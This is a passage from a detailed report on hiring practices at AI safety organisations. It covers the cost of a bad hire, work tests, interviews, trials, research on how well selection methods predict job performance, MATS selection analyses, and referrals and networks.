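- The best candidate available now has a 40% chance of being a bad hire.
- A new search takes four months, costs $20,000 and lowers that chance to 15%.

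Waiting costs $80,000 (4 × $15,000 + $20,000). It lowers the chance of a bad hire by 25 percentage points, so waiting saves money only if a bad hire costs more than $320,000 ($80,000 ÷ 0.25).

| Assumption about the bad hire | Cost of a bad hire | Expected saving from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs five hiring rounds | $100,000 | $25,000 | Hire now |
| Does nothing useful and leaves after six months | $260,000 | $65,000 | Hire now |
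| Same, but also takes up half a colleague's time | $350,000 | $87,500 | Wait |
| Does nothing useful and leaves after 12 months | $440,000 | $110,000 | Wait |

The last three rows include $30,000 for each month the bad hire stays, plus $80,000 for finding a replacement. The third row also includes $90,000 for the colleague's lost work. The first row puts the cost of a bad hire at five times that of a hiring round, the top of the three-to-five range suggested by the commenter on animal advocacy careers. On that estimate, waiting makes no sense here. It becomes rational if a bad hire stays for a long time or takes up other people's time, which is more likely where supervisors are scarce.

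The new search also has to make a bad hire much less likely. If it lowered the chance only from 40% to 30%, a bad hire would have to cost more than $800,000 to justify the wait.

An employer whose first choice turns down an offer faces a similar decision about whether to hire the second choice. Leaders of effective altruism organisations surveyed in 2024 valued the first choice at a median of $50,000 more than the second for junior jobs and $225,000 more for senior ones. With the same vacancy and search costs, waiting for someone as good as the first choice would be worthwhile for up to two months for a junior job and almost 14 months for a senior one.

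Those estimates are probably too high. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* dismissed them partly because only seven people had answered. A commenter added that the leaders had probably seen their first choices at work but could only imagine how the others would have done. If the true difference for a senior job were a third of the estimate, the longest delay worth accepting would be under four months, so the new search would no longer be worthwhile.

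Waiting is harder to justify when the work is urgent. If a good employee's work were worth $60,000 a month instead of $30,000, four months of vacancy and a new search would cost $200,000. Avoiding even a bad hire who stayed six months and took up half a colleague's time would then no longer be worth the wait. An employer that believes the next few years are decisive should therefore accept more hiring risk than it otherwise would, unless it expects a bad hire to do unusually serious damage.

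## Work tests, interviews and paid trials

Much of the best evidence an employer can get before making an offer comes from watching candidates do some of the work. But a test that closely resembles the job takes longer, and most people who take it won't get the job.

### Written tests

GovAI's *Research Scholar* advertises a one-year post with four hiring stages: a written application, an abstract reasoning assessment, a paid remote work test (sometimes two), and two interviews with reference checks. The reasoning assessment in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* takes applicants about 20 minutes and needs no human marker, but it can't show whether they can write a clear policy memo.

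In 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a nonprofit with offices in Berlin, gave applicants for an operations job a written work test with seven tasks to finish in 120 minutes. Applicants for a research job took one timed test and one untimed test. EAF later leaned towards using only timed tests, because applicants hadn't done terrible work under time pressure. However, the time limit left room only for adequate answers, so the test couldn't identify people who would do excellent work given more time.

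EAF's markers didn't see names, and they marked one task at a time across all candidates. Mieux Donner, a French nonprofit that raises money for effective charities, also wrote down in advance what a 6 or an 8 out of 10 would look like. About a month after the application stage of its 2026 hiring round, it re-marked five applications without looking at the old scores, and no score changed significantly. This shows that the marking was consistent for those five applications, but not that it rewarded the right things. One of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 described a work test built around one set of skills for a job that mainly needed another.

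Employers differ on whether to pay for this time. Apollo Research's *We’re hiring* describes a take-home task without mentioning pay, while Timaeus, a research group that was hiring in January 2026, paid for its test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research, pays "when this is logistically possible".

| Employer | Take-home test | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Task close to the real job | 2 to 2.5 hours | Not mentioned |
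| ARC, 2025 | Maths and computer science puzzles | 3 hours | When possible |
| Timaeus | Simulation of the job | 4 hours | Yes |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Skills assessment, marked anonymously | 5 to 10 hours | Yes |
| GovAI | One or two remote work tests | Not given | Yes |
| METR | One or more work tests | Not given | Yes, with visa and other restrictions |
| UK AISI | Coding or subject exercise | Not given | Not mentioned |

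In 2024 METR promised pay only for tests of two hours or more, a sensible minimum, because paying hundreds of people for 20 minutes each would create a lot of paperwork. Longer unpaid tests favour people who can afford to work for nothing. Pay doesn't help candidates who have enough money but little free time, so employers also need to be honest about how long a test takes. Five of the professionals interviewed in 2026 said that good applications took much longer than employers had estimated.

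### Coding tests and research exercises

MATS and Astra, a fellowship based in Berkeley, accept the same CodeSignal coding test. Candidates have to keep changing a program they have already written, so tidy code helps. yeedrag, the student who applied to seven fellowships, spent two hours on the test and scored 600 out of 600 but got no offer from MATS, and knew people who had got in with 480 or 500. Many mentors apparently give the score little weight once it is good enough.

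Other coding tests are harder to interpret. London AI Safety Research Labs, another fellowship, set programming problems and multiple-choice questions about older machine learning methods. yeedrag guessed many of the multiple-choice answers and still scored 544 out of 600. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI let internship applicants choose one of three problems. yeedrag had heard that one was much harder than the others. If so, a low score might reflect a bad choice of problem.

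A live coding interview shows how a candidate thinks as well as whether the code runs. In an Astra interview with Google DeepMind, yeedrag had about seven minutes for a problem and didn't finish it, but explained the solution aloud and later received an offer. These interviews can also underrate good programmers who work badly while a stranger watches.

Research exercises test whether candidates can choose a good question and learn from the answer. Astra gave candidates five hours to form hypotheses on a set topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. yeedrag also spent seven hours on essay tests from Redwood Research and UK AISI, which both take Astra fellows. In these tests, candidates had to propose research questions or give opinions on a phenomenon or research plan. Redwood Research's careers page doesn't list hiring stages, so applicants for its staff jobs can't tell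 from it whether to expect similar tests.

A five-hour test can show how a candidate starts a project, but not whether they would notice after two months that it was failing. Essay prompts also favour people who have read the employer's papers, which is reasonable if the job requires that knowledge on the first day, but less so if a new employee could learn it in a few weeks.

### AI assistance during tests

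Fortune (2025) reported in May that Anthropic wanted applicants to write without AI so that it could judge their own communication skills. Two months later, the company changed its rules. According to Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), applicants should write the first draft of their CV and answers themselves and may then use Claude to improve it. They can't use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says they can.

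UK AISI's listing for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which had a deadline in September 2026, also permits AI in applications as long as every example is true and comes from the applicant's own experience. Civil service guidance from Government Digital and Data prohibits AI in interviews and live assessments. A take-home test is neither an application form nor a live assessment, so candidates should ask which rule applies.

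A ban on AI is hard to enforce when candidates work at home. The MATS coding test forbids AI, but nobody watches people take it, so honest candidates may compete with others who cheat. Employers can try to write tests that AI does badly on, but these stop working as models improve. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes an Anthropic test in which engineers speed up code for a simulated AI chip. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024, and it has helped Anthropic hire dozens of people. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that Anthropic had to revise the test three times. After Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best candidates within the two-hour limit, the company switched to tasks with unusual constraints, inspired by programming puzzles, which may be harder for a model but are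 also less like the job.

Mieux Donner instead let applicants use AI and raised the standard. It ran each question through the leading models and set its scale so that a typical ChatGPT answer scored about 5 out of 10. It also took points off for obvious AI text. Of the 66 applications that lost points for this, 18 passed the first stage (27%, compared with 45% of all applications). None of the seven that Mieux Donner judged to be pure copies passed, but 16 of the 43 with only an awkward phrase or two did.

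That approach makes more sense than a ban for most take-home tests, especially at an employer like Apollo Research, which wants people who use AI tools fluently every day. Employers still have to check whether candidates understand what they submitted. For the biology job, UK AISI has candidates discuss their take-home test with one of its specialists, who can ask why they chose one method over another.

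### Interviews

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against criteria agreed beforehand. Apollo Research typically holds three one-hour interviews about the work, followed by an hour with its leaders on motivation and fit. For the biology job, UK AISI has separate technical and behavioural interviews and a 30-minute conversation with senior leadership. AISI doesn't require candidates to use STAR, a common format for interview answers (situation, task, action, result).

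Anthropic's process can include up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*. One is a "culture interview" about values and ethical dilemmas, in which the company expects candidates to think critically about it. The ERA fellowship starts with a recorded interview. Candidates see a question, think for 30 seconds and record an answer of up to five minutes, which they may redo once. This format avoids scheduling but rules out follow-up questions.

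Interviews add little if they repeat earlier stages. EAF held two structured 45-minute interviews and concluded that it had learned little from them, because the application form had already covered past behaviour and the work test had covered skills. It considered using later interviews to test independent thinking and reasoning in real time.

Interviewers can also ask about the wrong things. In the 2026 interviews, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that instead measured familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events someone had attended. In eight accounts, experienced candidates faced interviewers who were still learning to assess their profession, and some of these interviewers relied heavily on AI-generated questions. An operations director with 15 years' experience may do badly in such an interview because the interviewer doesn't recognise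 a good answer.

### Trials of days or weeks

A trial shows the employer how a candidate asks for help, responds to criticism and handles several tasks at once. It also shows the candidate what the manager is like. In 2024 METR usually ended its hiring process with a trial of a few weeks, which it has since cut to about two days. METR covers travel costs, but visa and other restrictions can limit the pay.

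EAF's trial lasted a week. Research candidates did two projects, operations candidates did five, and everyone met with each member of staff. Afterwards, the managers discussed each candidate at length and collected colleagues' impressions. EAF found the week very useful but admitted that some of its instructions had been unclear, which can make a candidate look slow. This problem was hardest to fix for the one candidate who took part remotely.

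Even a well-paid trial excludes people who can't leave their job or family duties for long enough. A parent may manage two days by taking leave and arranging childcare, but few employers will give someone two weeks off to try out another job. Some AI safety employers offer a different test to candidates who can't do a trial. This helps only if they give its results the same weight, which is hard for a manager who has worked beside one candidate for two weeks and has only test results for another.

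After the 2018 round, EAF considered letting candidates choose between a one-week and a four-week trial. Years later, a commenter objected that most people would have to quit their jobs for the longer trial, and that EAF had made offers to only two of its four trial candidates. If finding another job takes three months, a candidate who quits with an even chance of rejection loses an average of six weeks' pay. Candidates who chose the shorter trial would have less time to prove themselves.

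Some organisations use longer placements for the same purpose. Most members of ARC first joined as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and people who want a permanent job straight away have to meet a much higher standard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team* advertised an eight-week fellowship for 2026 whose main goals included finding full-time staff. Fellows spend a week choosing a project and seven weeks working on it.

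Fellowships are harder than a four-week trial to combine with a job or children, but a fellow who doesn't get hired still leaves with finished work and a referee. A four-week trial takes more than most people's annual leave and still isn't long enough for most research projects. It may also be too short for the employer to assess the candidate, since some employers told MATS Research that even three months was often too short to judge independence. A two-day trial with good references is better for experienced people, and a fellowship is better for those who still need to build a record.

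### Two hiring rounds

EAF used an early version of this process for two jobs in its 2018 hiring round. The middle two numbers in the table come from the scores EAF analysed.

| Stage | What candidates did | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Application | CV, 13 written answers and a 40-minute reasoning test | 66 |
| Work tests | About two hours for operations, four for research | 16 |
| Interviews | Two of 45 minutes | 10 |
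| Trial | One week, while EAF called referees | 4 |
| Result | Two job offers and one extended trial | 3 |

EAF finished its hiring round six weeks after the application deadline. Its staff spent about 400 hours on the round, or 200 for each job offer, but expected the next round to take about 250 hours because they had already designed the process. They thought the application form had been too long and planned to cut it to between three and five questions.

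One process described in the 2026 interviews was much slower. A senior professional who applied to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry. This is one person's account, and the employer may have had reasons for the delay that the candidate didn't know about.

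The candidate spent most of the eight months waiting, even if the trial lasted two weeks, so faster replies would have helped more than shorter tests. Mieux Donner also replied slowly when one person ran the organisation and reviewed every application. It promised replies in one to two weeks but sometimes took almost three, and the candidates who withdrew did so mainly because they had found other jobs. Apollo Research aims to have successful candidates start within three months of applying.

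### The cost to all applicants

If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total, about a year of full-time work. The unsuccessful applicants spend 1,996 of those hours. Some of that time is useful, because people learn from a test or reuse their answers elsewhere, but most of it produces nothing. Even if 90% of the applications were careless, AI-written and took almost no time, the other 50 applicants would still spend 200 hours.

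The employer can cut the total by putting the short stages first. Suppose the four hours consist of a half-hour form, a half-hour test and a three-hour work test:

| Stage | Everyone does every stage | Short stages first |
|---|---|---|
| Form, 0.5 hours | 500 people, 250 hours | 500 people, 250 hours |
| Short test, 0.5 hours | 500 people, 250 hours | 150 people, 75 hours |
| Work test, 3 hours | 500 people, 1,500 hours | 40 people, 120 hours |
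| Total | 2,000 hours | 445 hours |

This saves 78% of the applicants' time. It also makes it more affordable to pay them for the work test. At $50 an hour, paying 40 people would cost the employer $6,000, compared with $75,000 for 500.

The saving is worthwhile only if the short stages let the best candidates through. If scores on those stages were unrelated to performance on the work test, the best candidate would have only an 8% chance of reaching it (40 ÷ 500). This is a real risk, because Mieux Donner found almost no correlation between scores on its written application and on its practical tasks. It let 45% of applicants through the written stage and only 17% through the tasks, so the weaker test rejected a smaller share. A short sample of the real work would probably be a better first test than another essay about motivation.

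Employers can also share tests or use one application for several jobs. Astra used the MATS coding score, which saved the applicant yeedrag two hours, and GovAI accepts one application for both its Research Scholar and Research Fellow jobs. yeedrag's seven applications still took about 60 hours in total. MATS took 22 of those hours, while ERA, which made an offer, took only 3.5.

### Feedback to rejected candidates

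Apollo Research, like Anthropic, gives no feedback on CVs. It also gives none on screening calls. An anonymous UK AISI candidate wrote in Glassdoor's *Entretien pour Operations Associate* (2026) that the only feedback after three interviews was a score from 1 to 7.

Mieux Donner gave every rejected candidate comments on each exercise and phoned those who had reached the final interview. It said this took about two minutes more per person than not replying, and estimated four to six extra hours for the round. Two minutes for each of the 421 people it didn't hire would be 14 hours, which is still less than a tenth of the 160 hours it spent on hiring. About half of the rejection emails got a reply, and only two replies were negative.

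Mieux Donner wrote its feedback quickly because it had already scored each exercise against fixed criteria. An employer that rejects people on a general impression would have to work out its reasons afterwards, and might give a vague answer to avoid an argument. Large employers could still give individual comments to everyone who completes a long test and send a general explanation to those rejected earlier. At least one AI safety organisation has tried something similar, giving group feedback for each stage.

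Candidates may withhold feedback from employers. One of the professionals interviewed in 2026 held back criticism of an organisation because it also acted as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. EAF partly avoided this problem by sending every rejected candidate an anonymous feedback form. From the responses, it learned that its advertisement had seemed to say that a two-hour work test would take four days.

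## How well selection predicts performance on the job

An employer that hires on a work test assumes that people who do well on the test will do well in the job. Predictive validity, the correlation between people's selection scores and their later performance, measures how far this is true. A correlation of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they put everyone in the right order.

Suppose an employer tests 200 people and hires them all. If the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.40, about 63 of the 100 higher scorers will end up in the better-performing half of the staff, compared with 50 if names were picked at random. Such a test is valuable to someone hiring hundreds of people, but more than a third of its predictions about which half a person will end up in are wrong.

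### Research on selection methods

For more than 20 years the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the research behind these figures and lowered most of them. The last column of the table converts the new estimates into the picture above, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

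| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Better performers among the 100 higher scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52 |

The figures are lower mainly because of a correction for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when researchers observe only people selected for high scores. To make the correction, researchers need to know how widely scores varied among all applicants, which few studies record. The older analysis of interviews had this information for 14 of 245 studies and applied the average correction to all of them.

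That was a mistake because about 80% of studies in this field test people who already have the job. Their employers hired them by some other method, so their scores on the new test still vary almost as much as applicants' scores would. For structured interviews, the correlation in the raw data was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues left out the range restriction correction, added a newer set of studies and got 0.42.

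The estimate of how well work samples predict job performance fell mostly because a newer analysis with better data replaced a review from 1974. The newer analysis covers 54 studies, 53 of them on current employees. It found a raw correlation of 0.26, which rises to 0.33 after correcting for unreliable performance ratings.

Some psychologists objected that making no correction for range restriction is also a judgement, and that it produces low estimates. The objection matters little for structured interviews and work samples, because even with the most range restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible for such studies, the estimates rise only to 0.45 and 0.36 respectively.

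The correlations also vary between workplaces. In about a tenth of them, the correlation would be below 0.18 for structured interviews and below 0.21 for work samples. An employer that isn't confident in its interviewers therefore has some reason to prefer a work sample, even though work samples have a lower average correlation. Work samples are less suitable for beginners who will learn the job after they start.

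AI safety employers rely heavily on work trials and reference checks, the two selection methods with the least evidence. The 1998 summary reported correlations with job performance of 0.44 for job tryouts, which resemble work trials, and 0.26 for reference checks, but Sackett and colleagues found too little information to revise either figure.

Employers can recover much of the lost accuracy by combining methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared every combination of five common methods. Their average correlation with job performance was 0.51 using the old estimates and 0.47 using the new ones.

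### The MATS composite score

These studies cover many occupations, but AI safety research may differ from all of them. The fullest evidence from the field is the MATS selection analysis of May 2026, a set of 31 short studies of the fellowship's applicants and fellows. The analysis, which also supplied the figures for the MATS funnel, is anonymous and has not been peer-reviewed.

The composite score is the weighted total of research, technical and soft skills that MATS gave applicants to the empirical track in summer 2026. The technical part is itself a weighted total:

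technical skills = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures how well the composite score predicts which applicants at least one mentor ranked. It uses a statistic called AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 among the 791 it counts as finalists, meaning those who applied to specific mentors in the third stage.

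The lower figure is the fairer one. MATS used the composite to decide who became a finalist, and mentors could hardly rank people who never reached them, so the first figure partly measures MATS's own decision. Mentors ranked 97 people from the top fifth of composite scores and only three from the bottom fifth. (The commentary claims that mentors ranked 60% to 70% of the top tenth, which is impossible, because that would be more than 100 people.)

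A mentor's ranking is also a prediction about the applicant, made before the fellowship begins, and the mentor may have looked at the same CV. Even the 0.68 figure therefore doesn't measure how well selection predicts later performance.

The composite predicted scores on an outside test less well. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a group of mentors within MATS and gave its applicants a five-hour engineering task that the two companies had designed separately from MATS's selection process. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the task score among the 87 people who completed the task. The 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from −0.17 to 0.26. These people had already passed several stages, so range restriction is severe, and the task itself may not predict research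 performance.

### Screening by language models

A language model graded the materials behind the composite, so the AUC of 0.68 also measures how well the model's grades agreed with mentors' choices. The model also advised which mentors each applicant would suit. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors almost never ranked someone the model had advised rejecting, and they ranked only about 3% of those it had advised advancing.

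MATS concludes that the model is useful as a screen but not for final decisions. Its usefulness as a screen needs more support, because mentors turn down nearly everyone. If a mentor ranks five out of 200 candidates, 97.5% of random rejections would also match the mentor's decision. Some of the agreement may also come from mentors who saw the model's advice and followed it.

A better check is to follow people with low grades who stay in the process anyway. MATS deliberately added 118 people with lower composite scores to the third stage, and mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 19% of all empirical finalists. Another 14 people failed the second stage but stayed in contention through one mentor's separate process, and mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through that process. The grades were therefore somewhat informative, but the cut-off also excluded people mentors wanted.

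### The coding test

Applicants to earlier cohorts took a standard coding test, and mentors later rated the fellows' performance. Test scores predicted admission to all three cohorts studied but did not predict mentors' ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* treats this as a robust finding. The intervals in the table follow from the sample sizes.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings | 95% interval |
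|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors scored fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, so half of the rating has little to do with programming. A single overall impression explained 60% to 70% of the differences in these scores. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow apparently gives high marks for everything, which MATS calls a halo effect. Mentors may also have different standards, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the marks reviewers gave fellows' research plans.

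#### Range restriction

The correlations cover only people whom MATS admitted, and the coding test had helped some of them get in. If an employer selects on the test alone, the correlation among those selected is:

restricted correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those selected divided by the spread among all applicants. Selecting the top 10% leaves a spread of 0.41, as Sackett and colleagues calculate. A true correlation of 0.40 then becomes:

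0.40 × 0.41 ÷ √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.168) = 0.18

One of the best available tests can therefore look weak when its scores are compared with performance only among the people who were admitted. A study of 57 fellows could easily miss a correlation of 0.18.

But range restriction is a less convincing explanation for the three cohorts together. The value of 0.18 lies inside the interval for cohort 9, slightly above the interval for cohort 7 and well above that for cohort 8. Pooling the cohorts gives a correlation of −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Range restriction on the test alone would shrink a strong positive correlation but could not eliminate it or turn it negative. MATS also admitted many people with middling coding scores, so selection narrowed the range of scores less than this calculation assumes.

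#### Selecting on several qualities

MATS looked at much more than coding, which can lower the correlation further. An applicant with a poor coding score gets in only by being impressive in some other way, while an excellent programmer can get in with less research experience. The weaker programmers who are admitted therefore tend to have other strengths. If those strengths also improve performance, they offset some or all of the advantage of coding well.

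The mentors' separate scores fit this explanation. The coding test's correlation with research execution was close to zero in every cohort (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04). Its correlation with commitment to the mission was more clearly negative (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as expected if MATS had admitted some strong programmers who were less committed to AI safety.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A programme admits the top 10% of applicants on a weighted total of their scores for coding and one other quality. The two scores are unrelated among applicants, and the other quality has a correlation of 0.40 with performance.

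| Coding test's correlation with performance, all applicants | Admitted only, if coding counts as much as the other quality | Admitted only, if coding counts half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

The last column is closer to what happened at MATS. In that column, the coding test would predict admission with an AUC of about 0.74, in line with the three cohorts, compared with 0.88 under equal weights. In both columns, a true correlation of 0.40 would produce a figure above the pooled interval, while a true correlation of 0.20 or 0 would produce one within it.

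The test's correlation with performance could still be 0.40 if coding had equal weight and the other quality had a correlation of 0.60 with performance. Among admitted people, the test's correlation would then be −0.03. But the two qualities together would have a correlation of 0.72 with performance, far above what psychologists usually achieve with several methods combined.

The data therefore suggest that the coding test doesn't strongly predict mentors' ratings, though it may predict them modestly. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Giving it less weight, or using it only to reject people who can't program, seems better supported than dropping it, because the fellows' ratings don't show how applicants with very low scores would have done.

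### Other parts of the application

Other information about applicants was somewhat related to their later results. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined several measures, such as education and reviewers' scores, and found that they accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The commentary wrongly gives all three figures as below 25%, but even the correct figures overstate the connection. The last two calculations used at least seven measures on 67 and 55 people, and seven columns of random numbers would account for 11% to 13% of the variation in groups that small.

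Later publications provide a check that doesn't depend on mentors' opinions. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application data predicted, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, which fellows would publish. These figures are also inflated, because MATS fitted and tested each formula on the same people, as few as 21 in one cohort. In the two most recent cohorts, a reviewer's score for earlier publications helped the prediction most.

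#### Referees

In summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Some of that gap reflects the applicants' experience, because people with such referees have usually worked in the field already.

The difference in later performance was much smaller. In cohort 9, the only one with both kinds of data, the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the 54 without one averaged 7.31. With groups this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* adds that knowing what type of referee a fellow had didn't improve predictions once reviewers' scores were available. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research did worse than the others, averaging 7.18 against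 7.67, although applicants with such a referee were more likely to be selected.

References may still be useful. The study recorded where referees worked but not what they wrote, so it can't show whether a detailed reference from a former manager predicts anything. It does suggest that an employer who has read the application properly shouldn't treat a familiar organisation's name as extra evidence.

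### Choosing between close candidates

MATS concludes that its reviewers can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". The general research supports this. If a selection score has a correlation of 0.40 with performance, the chance that the higher of two scorers is the better performer depends on the gap between them:

| Gap in scores | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
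|---|---|
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 53% |
| One standard deviation | 62% |
| Two standard deviations | 73% |

Rejection at the final stage is therefore weak evidence about a candidate's ability. If an employer interviews ten finalists, hires the one with the highest score, and the correlation between scores and job performance among them is 0.40, then on average nearly three of the nine people it rejects would have done the job better than the person it hired. A rejected finalist may succeed at the next employer without changing anything. Failing several early screens is better evidence that an application has a weakness, although employers with similar screens can repeat the same mistake.

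An employer with two close candidates gains little from another test of the same skill, and more from a measure of something different. Two unrelated measures that each have a correlation of 0.30 with performance have a combined correlation of 0.42. MATS's composite and a test in which finalists judged a proposed research direction were a promising pair. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, their correlation with each other was only 0.03, and each predicted mentors' rankings about equally well. Adding part of the test to the composite raised the AUC by about 0.05, though the gain could be due to chance.

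If the candidates are still close after that, the employer can reasonably choose between them based on something it knows for certain, such as who can start sooner or who has a skill the team lacks. Choosing at random would be about as accurate as relying on a small difference in scores, and much faster than another round of interviews.

Employers could also keep every candidate's scores and compare them with later performance to find out whether their own tests work. Detecting a correlation of 0.40 with reasonable confidence takes about 47 hires, even without range restriction, so a nonprofit that hires five people a year would need more than nine years on its own. Several employers that used the same test and pooled their records could find out in two or three years.

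## Referrals, personal networks and unadvertised jobs

Tests and interviews often leave an employer with several candidates it can't confidently rank. Someone who has worked with one of them may know things that tests don't show. Many AI safety employers therefore ask their contacts for names and opinions, and some fill jobs without advertising them.

People tend to call all of this networking, but it covers four different practices:

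| Practice | What the employer learns | What the candidate gains |
|---|---|---|
| Referral: someone suggests a candidate for an open process | A person it knows thinks the candidate is worth considering | A more careful reading, or a place in the next stage |
| Reference: a past collaborator describes the candidate's work | How the candidate worked over weeks or months | Evidence that a CV or test can't supply |
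| Direct approach: a recruiter contacts someone who hasn't applied | The person's record seems to fit the job | News of the job and a chance to ask about it |
| Closed round: the employer considers only people it knows or approaches | Nothing new, unless it also tests them | Far fewer competitors |

Suppose 20% of applicants pass an employer's application form and 1% of applicants are hired. A referral that takes someone straight to the work test raises their average chance of being hired from 1% to 5%, if referred candidates are as good as those who pass the form. In a closed round with five candidates for one job, each candidate has a 20% chance on average, and nobody else can be hired.

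Recruiters approach people directly because the best candidates may never apply. SaferAI's *Building a high talent density organization* recommends asking well-connected people about a specific skill, because asking who is "best" produces vaguer answers. It also describes asking people who don't want the job to suggest someone else, and many have spent time on calls doing so. Some recruiters at Coefficient Giving work mostly on finding and inviting candidates. They also build networks of people who can refer candidates, including grantees and community organisers, according to the organisation's *Recruiter*.

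### Why a known researcher's endorsement counts

According to MATS Research, employers short of supervisors learn more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from interviews or publications. Someone who has watched a candidate work for months can judge better than an interviewer whether that person can work alone. Employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

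An invented example shows why the source matters. Suppose 20% of candidates would succeed in a job. A researcher whom the employer knows strongly recommends 90% of those who would succeed and 10% of the others. A professor strongly recommends 95% and 90%. The chance that a recommended candidate would succeed is then:

- Recommended by the researcher: (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%
- Recommended by the professor: (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 21%

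The professor's praise is of almost no use to an employer, even if it is sincere. But an employer can easily overestimate how well the researcher judges people. At MATS, knowing what type of organisation a referee came from did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores.

Fellowships produce strong endorsements because mentors see fellows' work for weeks or months. Research collaborations can do the same. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reports that many outside researchers its members have advised now work on safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or UK AISI. Shared offices help because people from different organisations hear about each other's projects and remember each other when a recruiter asks for names.

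A conversation at a conference is much weaker evidence because it can't show whether someone finishes projects, but it may lead to work that does. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 advised job seekers to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington. Contacts may matter most to generalists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes personal connections as generalists' most promising route to a job, since most fellowships select for research skills.

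Finding paid work through volunteering and networking can be slow. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, described six months of volunteering, courses and events. Marais redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations and attended EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in London. These efforts had produced some promising leads but no paid contract.

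### Shared lists of candidates

Recruiters also look for candidates in other organisations' records. A forum user, gergo, published a list of 31 places to look and 19 Slack workspaces where an employer might post a job. The list still uses Open Philanthropy's old name, so some entries may be out of date. It includes:

- past participants in fellowships and courses, and in some cases unsuccessful applicants
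- people who have used career services such as Successif and Probably Good
- top applicants from Open Philanthropy's earlier hiring rounds
- conference attendees with relevant interests, if the organisers will share their details
- job boards, LinkedIn and public forum threads.

A rejected application can lead to a job elsewhere if the applicant has agreed to let the organisation share their details. Experienced professionals who have never applied for anything, taken a course or attended an event in the field will be on few lists of potential candidates. Career services for people changing fields partly fill this gap.

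For each job, the headhunting service at 80,000 Hours uses an AI system to search a database of more than 16,000 people, and a human headhunter refines the results. According to De Santis, who coordinated the service's recruitment post in August 2026, it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. It has helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. That is few compared with the number of searches, though hiring takes months and some placements may go unreported. About half the people employers hired after these searches had never been in the database.

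### How many jobs are never advertised

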